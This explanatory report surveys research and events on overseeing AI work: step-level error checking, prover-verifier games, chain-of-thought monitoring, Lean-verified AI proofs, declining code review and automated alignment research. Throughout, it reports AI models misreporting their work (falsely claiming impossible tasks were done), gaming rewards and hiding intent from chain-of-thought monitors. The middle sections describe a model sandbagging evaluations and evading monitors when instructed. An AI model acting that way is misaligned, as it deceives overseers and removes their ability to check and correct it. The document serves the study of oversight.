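Opus flagged 62.5 per cent of the wrong steps, and its score implies that it also flagged about 10 per cent of the correct ones. If false alarms were independent, about two-thirds of correct ten-step solutions would receive at least one. If detections were also independent, Opus would catch at least one error in 98 per cent of solutions with four errors, but it would catch the error in only 62.5 per cent of solutions with one. Better models probably make fewer mistakes per wrong solution, so their wrong solutions could be harder to reject even if the checker judges each step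 just as well.

Wang and colleagues also had three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, list errors separately, then either merged the lists or had the copies discuss them. Each copy alone did worse than Opus, but together they beat Opus, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points. Earlier experiments found little benefit from majority votes among copies of one model. Here the copies were searching for errors, so one could find an error the others had missed.

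A specific objection can also be much easier to check than the solution. One solution to an olympiad problem included the claim that every root of a certain equation except 1 was smaller than 1 in absolute value. A checker pointed out that in the simplest case the equation is r² + r − 2 = 0, which has the root −2. Someone who couldn't solve the problem can confirm this by substituting −2 into the equation.

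The benchmark measures only whether a checker picks the right step, not whether its explanation is correct. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues had a model retry 877 solutions in which the jury had found errors. The model succeeded 76.2 per cent of the time when given the explanations and the severity of each error, and 71.2 per cent when given only the locations of the errors. The explanations therefore seem to contain some useful information.

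### Correct steps that avoid the problem

A solution can have no wrong steps and still avoid what the problem was meant to test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) use the term "solution hacking" for when a model reaches the correct answer by guessing, searching or checking a remembered answer instead of deriving it. They found it in 2.2 per cent of cases on common problems, 28.3 per cent on olympiad problems and 37.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam.

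One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the number's sixth root (about 200,162), tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied sequences of primes until a product matched. It did not use the number theory the problem was supposed to require.

Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the check. The problem failed as a test of mathematical ability, but the answer is certainly right, because a number has only one factorisation into primes. An overseer who needed the six primes would have no reason to object. It is more worrying for oversight when the model finds an answer consistent with the question and never rules out the alternatives. In physics and chemistry, models also sometimes dropped a condition and solved an easier problem. Each step could then be valid for that problem even though the solution failed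 to answer the original one.

The rates are rough. Ren and colleagues tested their automatic judge on 300 solutions labelled by experts. It found 61 per cent of the shortcuts the experts had identified, so the researchers call their rates lower bounds. But it agreed with the experts on only 75 per cent of all the solutions, which implies that the experts had accepted about a third of the solutions it flagged. The rates could therefore be too high for some kinds of problem.

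Telling models to avoid shortcuts, and to abstain if they had no valid derivation, reduced accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems from 50.6 to 37.3 per cent. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 41.2 to 35.2 per cent. The models had previously answered every problem but now abstained on 27.3 per cent of them, which is safer than a lucky guess when an overseer cannot check the answer.

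### Making solutions easy to follow

Checking steps also requires that the checker can read them, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

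To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, to convince a much smaller one, the verifier. A prompt tells the prover whether to be helpful or sneaky. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The researchers train the verifier to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions, using a mixture from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover against this verifier. In the helpful role, it earns most for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the sneaky role, it earns most for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.
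3. They add the new solutions to the mixture and begin the next round with fresh copies of both models.

Each round trains the verifier on the tricks that fooled it in the previous one, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly made Shawna 9 but then calculated 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round, it made Shawna 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic there is correct, but the mistake is in translating the problem into equations.

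The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and people became better at judging its solutions. By the end, people judged its solutions about as well as they judged those the model had written before training. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model rewarded for correct answers alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60 per cent for the prover and 80 per cent for the other model.

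The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily. Kirchner and colleagues cannot rule out that poorly chosen settings caused both failures.

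The researchers were surprised that training against a small model helped people at all. In debates run by Carro and colleagues, people and weaker models responded quite differently to the same arguments. Whether the benefit transfers to people may depend on the task, since almost anyone could solve the problems in the training experiment with a little more time. The experiment therefore tested reading under time pressure, not judging work that the reader could not do. The training also required the correct answer to every problem. People became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds, but this finding came from a pilot study with design flaws.

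Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by separating solving from explaining. One model learns to solve problems, and a second, the translator, rewrites its solutions so that a small verifier can check them. The solver scored 57.0 per cent and the translated solutions 56.9, while their version of the original game scored only 22.3. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to follow. They count a translation as faithful if it keeps the same final answer, so a clear argument may have little to do with how the solver reached that answer. This is acceptable if the argument is sound, but it makes the translation poor evidence of what the solver was doing.

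### Why a chain of thought can be informative

An overseer looking for signs of trouble needs to see the model's written reasoning, even if it is untidy. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why this text can be informative. First, language models have a fixed number of layers, which limits how much calculation they can do before producing the next token. To do a longer calculation, a model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long multiplication. Second, models have difficulty keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

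The written reasoning may not be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. A model can do a short calculation entirely within its layers, without any of it appearing in the text. The text may also include reasons that played no part in the answer, as when a pupil copies a result and then writes out working to match. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that chains of thought are not guaranteed to reflect a model's internal computations but are often meaningfully correlated with them.

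A monitor can work without a complete record of the model's reasoning, because one sentence about cheating may be enough to prompt an investigation. Monitoring works best when the harmful act needs so much reasoning that the model has to write some of it down. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) makes this point and calls monitoring a useful layer of defence but "not a silver bullet".

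Researchers were cautiously optimistic about chain-of-thought monitoring in 2025. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere, called it promising but acknowledged that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. OpenAI tested it with 13 evaluations in 24 environments and found that reading a model's reasoning was far more effective than looking only at its outputs. Baker, in *The Importance and Fragility of CoT Monitorability*, reported that monitoring could be highly effective at catching misbehaviour during training and use, but warned that it might not survive further scaling and new algorithms.

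### How rewarding good-looking reasoning can backfire

Penalising a model whenever its reasoning reveals bad intent can train it to leave the intent out of its reasoning instead of behaving well, because either change avoids the penalty. Suppose a model cheats in 100 out of 1,000 attempts and its reasoning includes the cheating in 80 of them. A monitor catches those 80. If training penalises only what the monitor catches, the other 20 attempts keep their full reward. Training could then make hidden cheating more common while the monitor catches fewer cases, which would look like improvement.

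In 2023, Lightman and colleagues called process supervision inherently safer than rewarding outcomes because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. A year later, Kirchner and colleagues complicated that case by warning that any training pressure on the chain of thought could encourage a model to hide its intent. Both can be right, because judging whether a step is valid is different from judging intent. A reader can check from the text whether a mathematical step is valid, but a label on intent has to rely on what the model wrote, and rewarding that text makes it worse evidence of intent.

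Leaving the reasoning alone is also risky, because it can become unreadable. The solutions from Kirchner's first model became unintelligible when the researchers rewarded only correct answers, and Korbak lists drift away from readable English among the threats to monitoring. Kim and Lee use a separate model to write the explanation, which removes one reason to train the original reasoning for readability but does not prevent that reasoning from drifting.

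In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes how the company dealt with this choice. If training rewards the results of reasoning but not the reasoning itself, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad aim in its reasoning. OpenAI therefore hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first released reasoning model, from users. It did this mainly to avoid later pressure to make the chain of thought presentable, and secondarily to make the model harder for others to copy. OpenAI has since tried not to supervise the reasoning.

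### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes avoided detection during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the finding in the system card, OpenAI's detailed safety report, that monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths". Shorter reasoning therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole decline.

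These results mostly show what Astra can do when instructed to hide, not what it does by default. OpenAI also found no sign that it concealed messages in innocent-looking text, and judged it better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But where such flags depend on written reasoning, fewer flags could mean that a model behaves better or that it discloses less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation in its measure of how often Astra reasons about being graded or monitored, because the measure counts only reasoning in the chain of thought.

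Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on this kind of monitoring:

- Models now mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning down.

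The last of these weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to leave a trace, and a change in design could weaken it further. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly, and that part of its reasoning is therefore not in natural language. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers responded that the original report, by The Information, had caused undue alarm and that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique.

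Pachocki thinks the problem may be solvable. He suggests studying how different training objectives affect the chain of thought, and combining chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a model's internal activity. Even so, he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress.

### When every step is readable but the whole is not

Checking each step helps most in a strict deduction, where the conclusion is true if the premises are true and every step is valid. Nobody has to understand the whole argument, so an overseer can divide a thousand steps among many checkers.

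Longer arguments are harder to check reliably. Suppose a thousand-step argument contains one error, and a checker performs as Opus did on Hard2Verify. It would flag about 100 correct steps and miss the real error 37.5 per cent of the time. The overseer would have far fewer steps to review, but still couldn't rely on the result. This makes it hard to find the errors in obfuscated arguments. A program that checks formal proofs doesn't have this weakness, but it only works on arguments written in formal language.

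Checking each step can also miss an omitted case, or a conclusion that differs slightly from the claim it was meant to prove. Someone therefore has to check that the premises and conclusion match the original question, and that the cases cover every possibility. They may be able to do this without following the steps in between.

For fuzzy tasks, valid steps may not produce a good result. Every step of a research plan can be sensible even though the plan addresses the wrong question or leaves out a better method. Checking the steps can reveal a bad plan but isn't enough to show that a plan is good.

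## What happens when reviewers cannot follow the work

People already rely on AI work that no reviewer has fully understood, including mathematical proofs and software that AI companies use in their own research. These cases show what reviewers do outside an experiment, but they have no control group and often no ground truth. One case can prove that something is possible, but not how often it happens or what caused it, especially when a company has chosen which results to publish.

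### Proofs too long to read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

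A small part of Lean, called the kernel, can check proofs of almost any length for gaps between the axioms and the conclusion. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he found it with help from Claude and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading a line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean said it had run the code through its checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

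The kernel could contain a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. In September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that people tested the Lean version of the proof with checkers they had built themselves, and it passed. A second kernel usually adds more protection than a second AI judge, because AI judges tend to make the same mistakes.

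In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a result because Lean accepts it is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. That is a reasonable standard for understanding mathematics, but most readers of a refereed proof also trust an authority, and human refereeing can fail on long proofs. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes what happened with Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. After years of review, the referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to check it by computer.

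### Checking that the theorem is the right one

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone wrote the conjecture in Lean but defined "prime" to include every odd number, the proof would be trivial, because any even number n is the sum of the odd numbers 1 and n − 1. Lean would accept the proof, but it would not prove the real conjecture.

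People therefore have to read the statement and its definitions, even if they never read the proof. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a blog post about OpenAI's release by the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians. According to the post, 290 theorems came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, the post adds, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that Lean had verified its main result.

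A correct formal statement still doesn't show that the written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish finding any Lean proof of a theorem from faithfully translating a particular written argument. An AI system asked to translate a faulty argument might quietly replace it with a valid one. The paper shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to its written proof.

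Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the code, if it states the theorem correctly, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a technique from the paper still has to check the paper.

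Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. So no program can translate every text faithfully, but people may still be able to check one short statement.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that a set of equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces has a sound mathematical basis. This is part of a famous open problem with a $1 million prize. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the Lean version matched the problem and declared themselves satisfied, though even experts can disagree about whether a statement is the right one. The code is about a million lines long. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and the physicists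 said "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

Having people judge the statement while a computer checks the argument is a sensible division of work. But *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that the result does not meet the prize's conditions. Under the official description, proving a weak form of existence is not enough unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. According to the post, OpenAI proved only the weak form. Rerunning Lean can't settle this dispute because it is about what the prize requires.

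### Results without a formal proof

In late November, about 42 per cent of the release's main results had Lean versions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Checking the others depends on human readers or further formalisation. Within about a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 others.

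Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found it in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. If outside experts found it, the case is some evidence that public review can work quickly. Otherwise, we can learn little from it about what outsiders can catch.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4 per cent of the release. That figure does not measure how many manuscripts contain errors, because it does not distinguish those that experts have found to be correct from those that nobody has read closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

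Few people can do this reading. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. Rejecting it for the writing would have been fair, but the theorem could still be true.

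Researchers may use a result before anyone has checked it. OpenAI's release included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim as saying the result simplified his own work. He also said he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, which still awaited verification. If it is wrong, any work that depends on it will need repair.

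The backlog may shrink as AI systems get better at writing formal proofs. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution and only 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint. Buzzard had planned a five-year project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and de Moura says AI finished it in 11 days.

### Code that people review less closely

Programmers can also prove that software meets a specification, but de Moura told Superinteressante that this used to cost ten times as much as writing the program. It was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography. AI could make such proofs much cheaper, but someone would still have to specify exactly what the program should do, which nobody has done for most software. Companies therefore rely largely on tests and on people reviewing one another's code.

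Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for signs that people are reading less closely. They studied public AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review proposed changes. The data covered 224 organisations and between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written changes, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026.

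The median regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code by the end of the period. The number of comments reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of its 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes.

By a rough calculation, the reviewers were not necessarily working less. If a contributor writes 2.83 times as much code and receives 36 to 46 per cent as many comments per line, the total number of comments is 1.0 to 1.3 times what it was. The two figures come from somewhat different groups, so this is only an illustration, but it is consistent with reviewers spreading about the same effort over much more code.

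The link between AI use and whether a person reviewed a change at all was less clear. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes without signs of AI use, the same as in 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight. For 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes in a quarter, the rate was less than 30 per cent in the full data and about 40 per cent in projects active throughout the study. In 2024, the rate for such accounts was about 50 per cent.

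Fewer comments could also mean that the code was better or that AI reviewers had already caught the obvious problems. The researchers counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on each change, which would lower the measured rate if large changes became more common. They also could not detect all AI use, so some changes in the comparison group were probably AI-written. The study shows that comments per line fell, but not that reviewers missed more bugs.

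Public projects may also differ from the private work of AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also quote an Anthropic employee who realised, on days when everything broke, that they had no idea what they had been doing. These remarks show that some staff have lost track of their work, but we can't tell from them how many.

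Relying on AI may also make people worse reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the GitHub trends, but the experiments covered learning one new tool, not years of professional work.

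### Do AI companies use scalable oversight?

Bodkin and colleagues state that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols "in production", meaning in its regular development work. They give no source, and the claim would be hard to confirm because companies do not publish everything about how they train and supervise their models.

The claim is too strong if "scalable oversight" includes any use of AI to help supervise AI. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models to monitor chains of thought and spot attempted misuse before late 2025, and Anthropic has built agents that audit new models. RLAIF also uses AI judges to train models.

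The claim is more plausible for debate, recursive reward modelling and similar procedures. Google DeepMind's debate training was a research experiment. OpenAI tested a critic on ChatGPT training data, and Anthropic tried a weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4. Both came closer to production but were still trials. A company could be using one of these methods without saying so.

Bodkin and colleagues also point out that these methods mainly address work that is too difficult for people to judge. Reviewers can lose track much sooner if there is too much work, even when they could understand any single piece of it.

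### Testing whether staff understand the work

As a remedy, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. Outside auditors would pick an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. They would study the records and call in the people responsible at short notice. The meeting would resemble a doctoral oral exam and might last up to 90 minutes. Staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

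At least one person would need to thoroughly understand each important part of the design, what the software does and how the team made its decisions. The team would need to know the results and their analysis well. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if the field doesn't know. If the team failed, the company would have to pause releases of anything that depended on the work until the auditors confirmed that the team understood it.

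The auditors could check only a sample. If a share f of all projects would fail, and they choose n at random, the chance that they find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25 per cent, 17 random audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 5 per cent, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. But if 250 of a company's 1,000 projects would fail, 17 audits would identify only about four of them. Random audits are therefore better at detecting that staff are losing the ability to follow the work than at certifying a particular model.

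Understanding is also different from correctness. Nobody could explain 17 million lines of Lean in 90 minutes, yet there is good reason to believe the theorem. And a team can understand its training method thoroughly and still miss a flaw in it. Audits would be most useful for research with no equivalent of Lean's kernel, where human understanding is one of the few checks available.

No AI company has tried the method, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading scheme immature. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access might hesitate to fail it. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, which would make audits easier to arrange. Neither promise covers testing what staff understand.

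### Should AI do the safety research?

The dispute is sharpest over alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. This research helps companies decide whether a model is safe to build or release.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks people do not have to work out how to align superhuman AI by themselves. Transformer quotes him describing a "much easier" goal of building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. That model could then help align its successors. Leike also says leading models have become more aligned with every generation.

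Supporters of using AI to do safety research worry that if AI speeds up the development of more capable systems while people still do the safety research by hand, researchers will be less prepared with each new system. In Anthropic's April experiment, AI agents outperformed two of the company's researchers on an alignment problem, but nobody has a set of correct answers to check against when deciding whether a new model is safe.

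*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at AISI, argues that a plan like Leike's could fail even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work. In the plan it examines, people and AI agents study the next generation of agents and estimate the probability that it is secretly pursuing aims of its own. Companies cannot safely test this by giving a powerful system the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to use safer tests and judge what the results imply. People are often bad at such judgements.

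They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose the chance that a model has hidden aims is 50 per cent at first, and ten research papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024, or a probability of about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that the assumption is false and the papers are worthless. The probability is then about

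0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 5%

This is about 50 times higher, even if every paper's own calculations are correct. Agents that share training data and methods may be especially likely to share assumptions. The AISI researchers doubt that debate or recursive reward modelling would solve this, because neither offers a good way to combine correlated evidence. A critic could point out the shared assumption, but the judge would still have to decide how likely it was to be false.

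Human researchers make these mistakes too. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. The AISI researchers argue that alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct a mistake, because the first clear sign of it could be a dangerous system already in use.

They also expect AI errors to be harder to catch than human ones, partly because training on human approval favours mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For instance, an agent might save a test for hidden aims in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The paper does not measure how often AI-written safety research is wrong, but it cites evidence that current models misreport their work.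 When a coding task was impossible, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed it 29 per cent of the time.

A supporter of Leike's plan could reply that automated research should be compared with rushed human research, which also contains shared assumptions and undetected errors. People could also start by giving agents tasks with clear tests, such as writing code for experiments, and keep the difficult judgements for themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* expects early automation to work this way but warns that even apparently clear tasks involve judgement. For example, an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results. A reviewer who checks only that the code runs would miss poor decisions about either.

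Leike's observation that models are improving is also open to question. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher quoted by Transformer, considers good behaviour in chatbots "very little evidence" about how more capable systems will behave when they work independently. The article also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes failed to mention glaring problems in its work but identified them at once when users asked. This is a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its work, but it is also mildly encouraging for oversight, because a second copy of the model acting as a critic might find such problems.

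In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and was one of the first to propose amplification and debate, gave three public lectures on the risk that AI systems take control from people. He described the current fixes as "promising but partial". According to the published summary, he believes training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalising cheating sometimes trains them to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, Leike's plan could fail at its first step, because the first AI researcher might not deserve the trust that the rest of the plan depends on. The AISI argument does not cover this danger, so Christiano's concern is an additional objection to the plan.

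Leike and Christiano could both be right about recent models. A model's average behaviour can improve while its remaining failures become harder to detect. OpenAI reported something similar about GPT-6 Astra, which it found better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. They draw different conclusions about what to do. Christiano thinks developers may need to slow down or stop on their current path. Slowing down would give reviewers more time and weaken the main argument for handing safety research to AI, which is that people cannot keep up. But more time helps only if reviewers can eventually understand the work, and they may never be able to understand some of the hardest judgements in alignment research.
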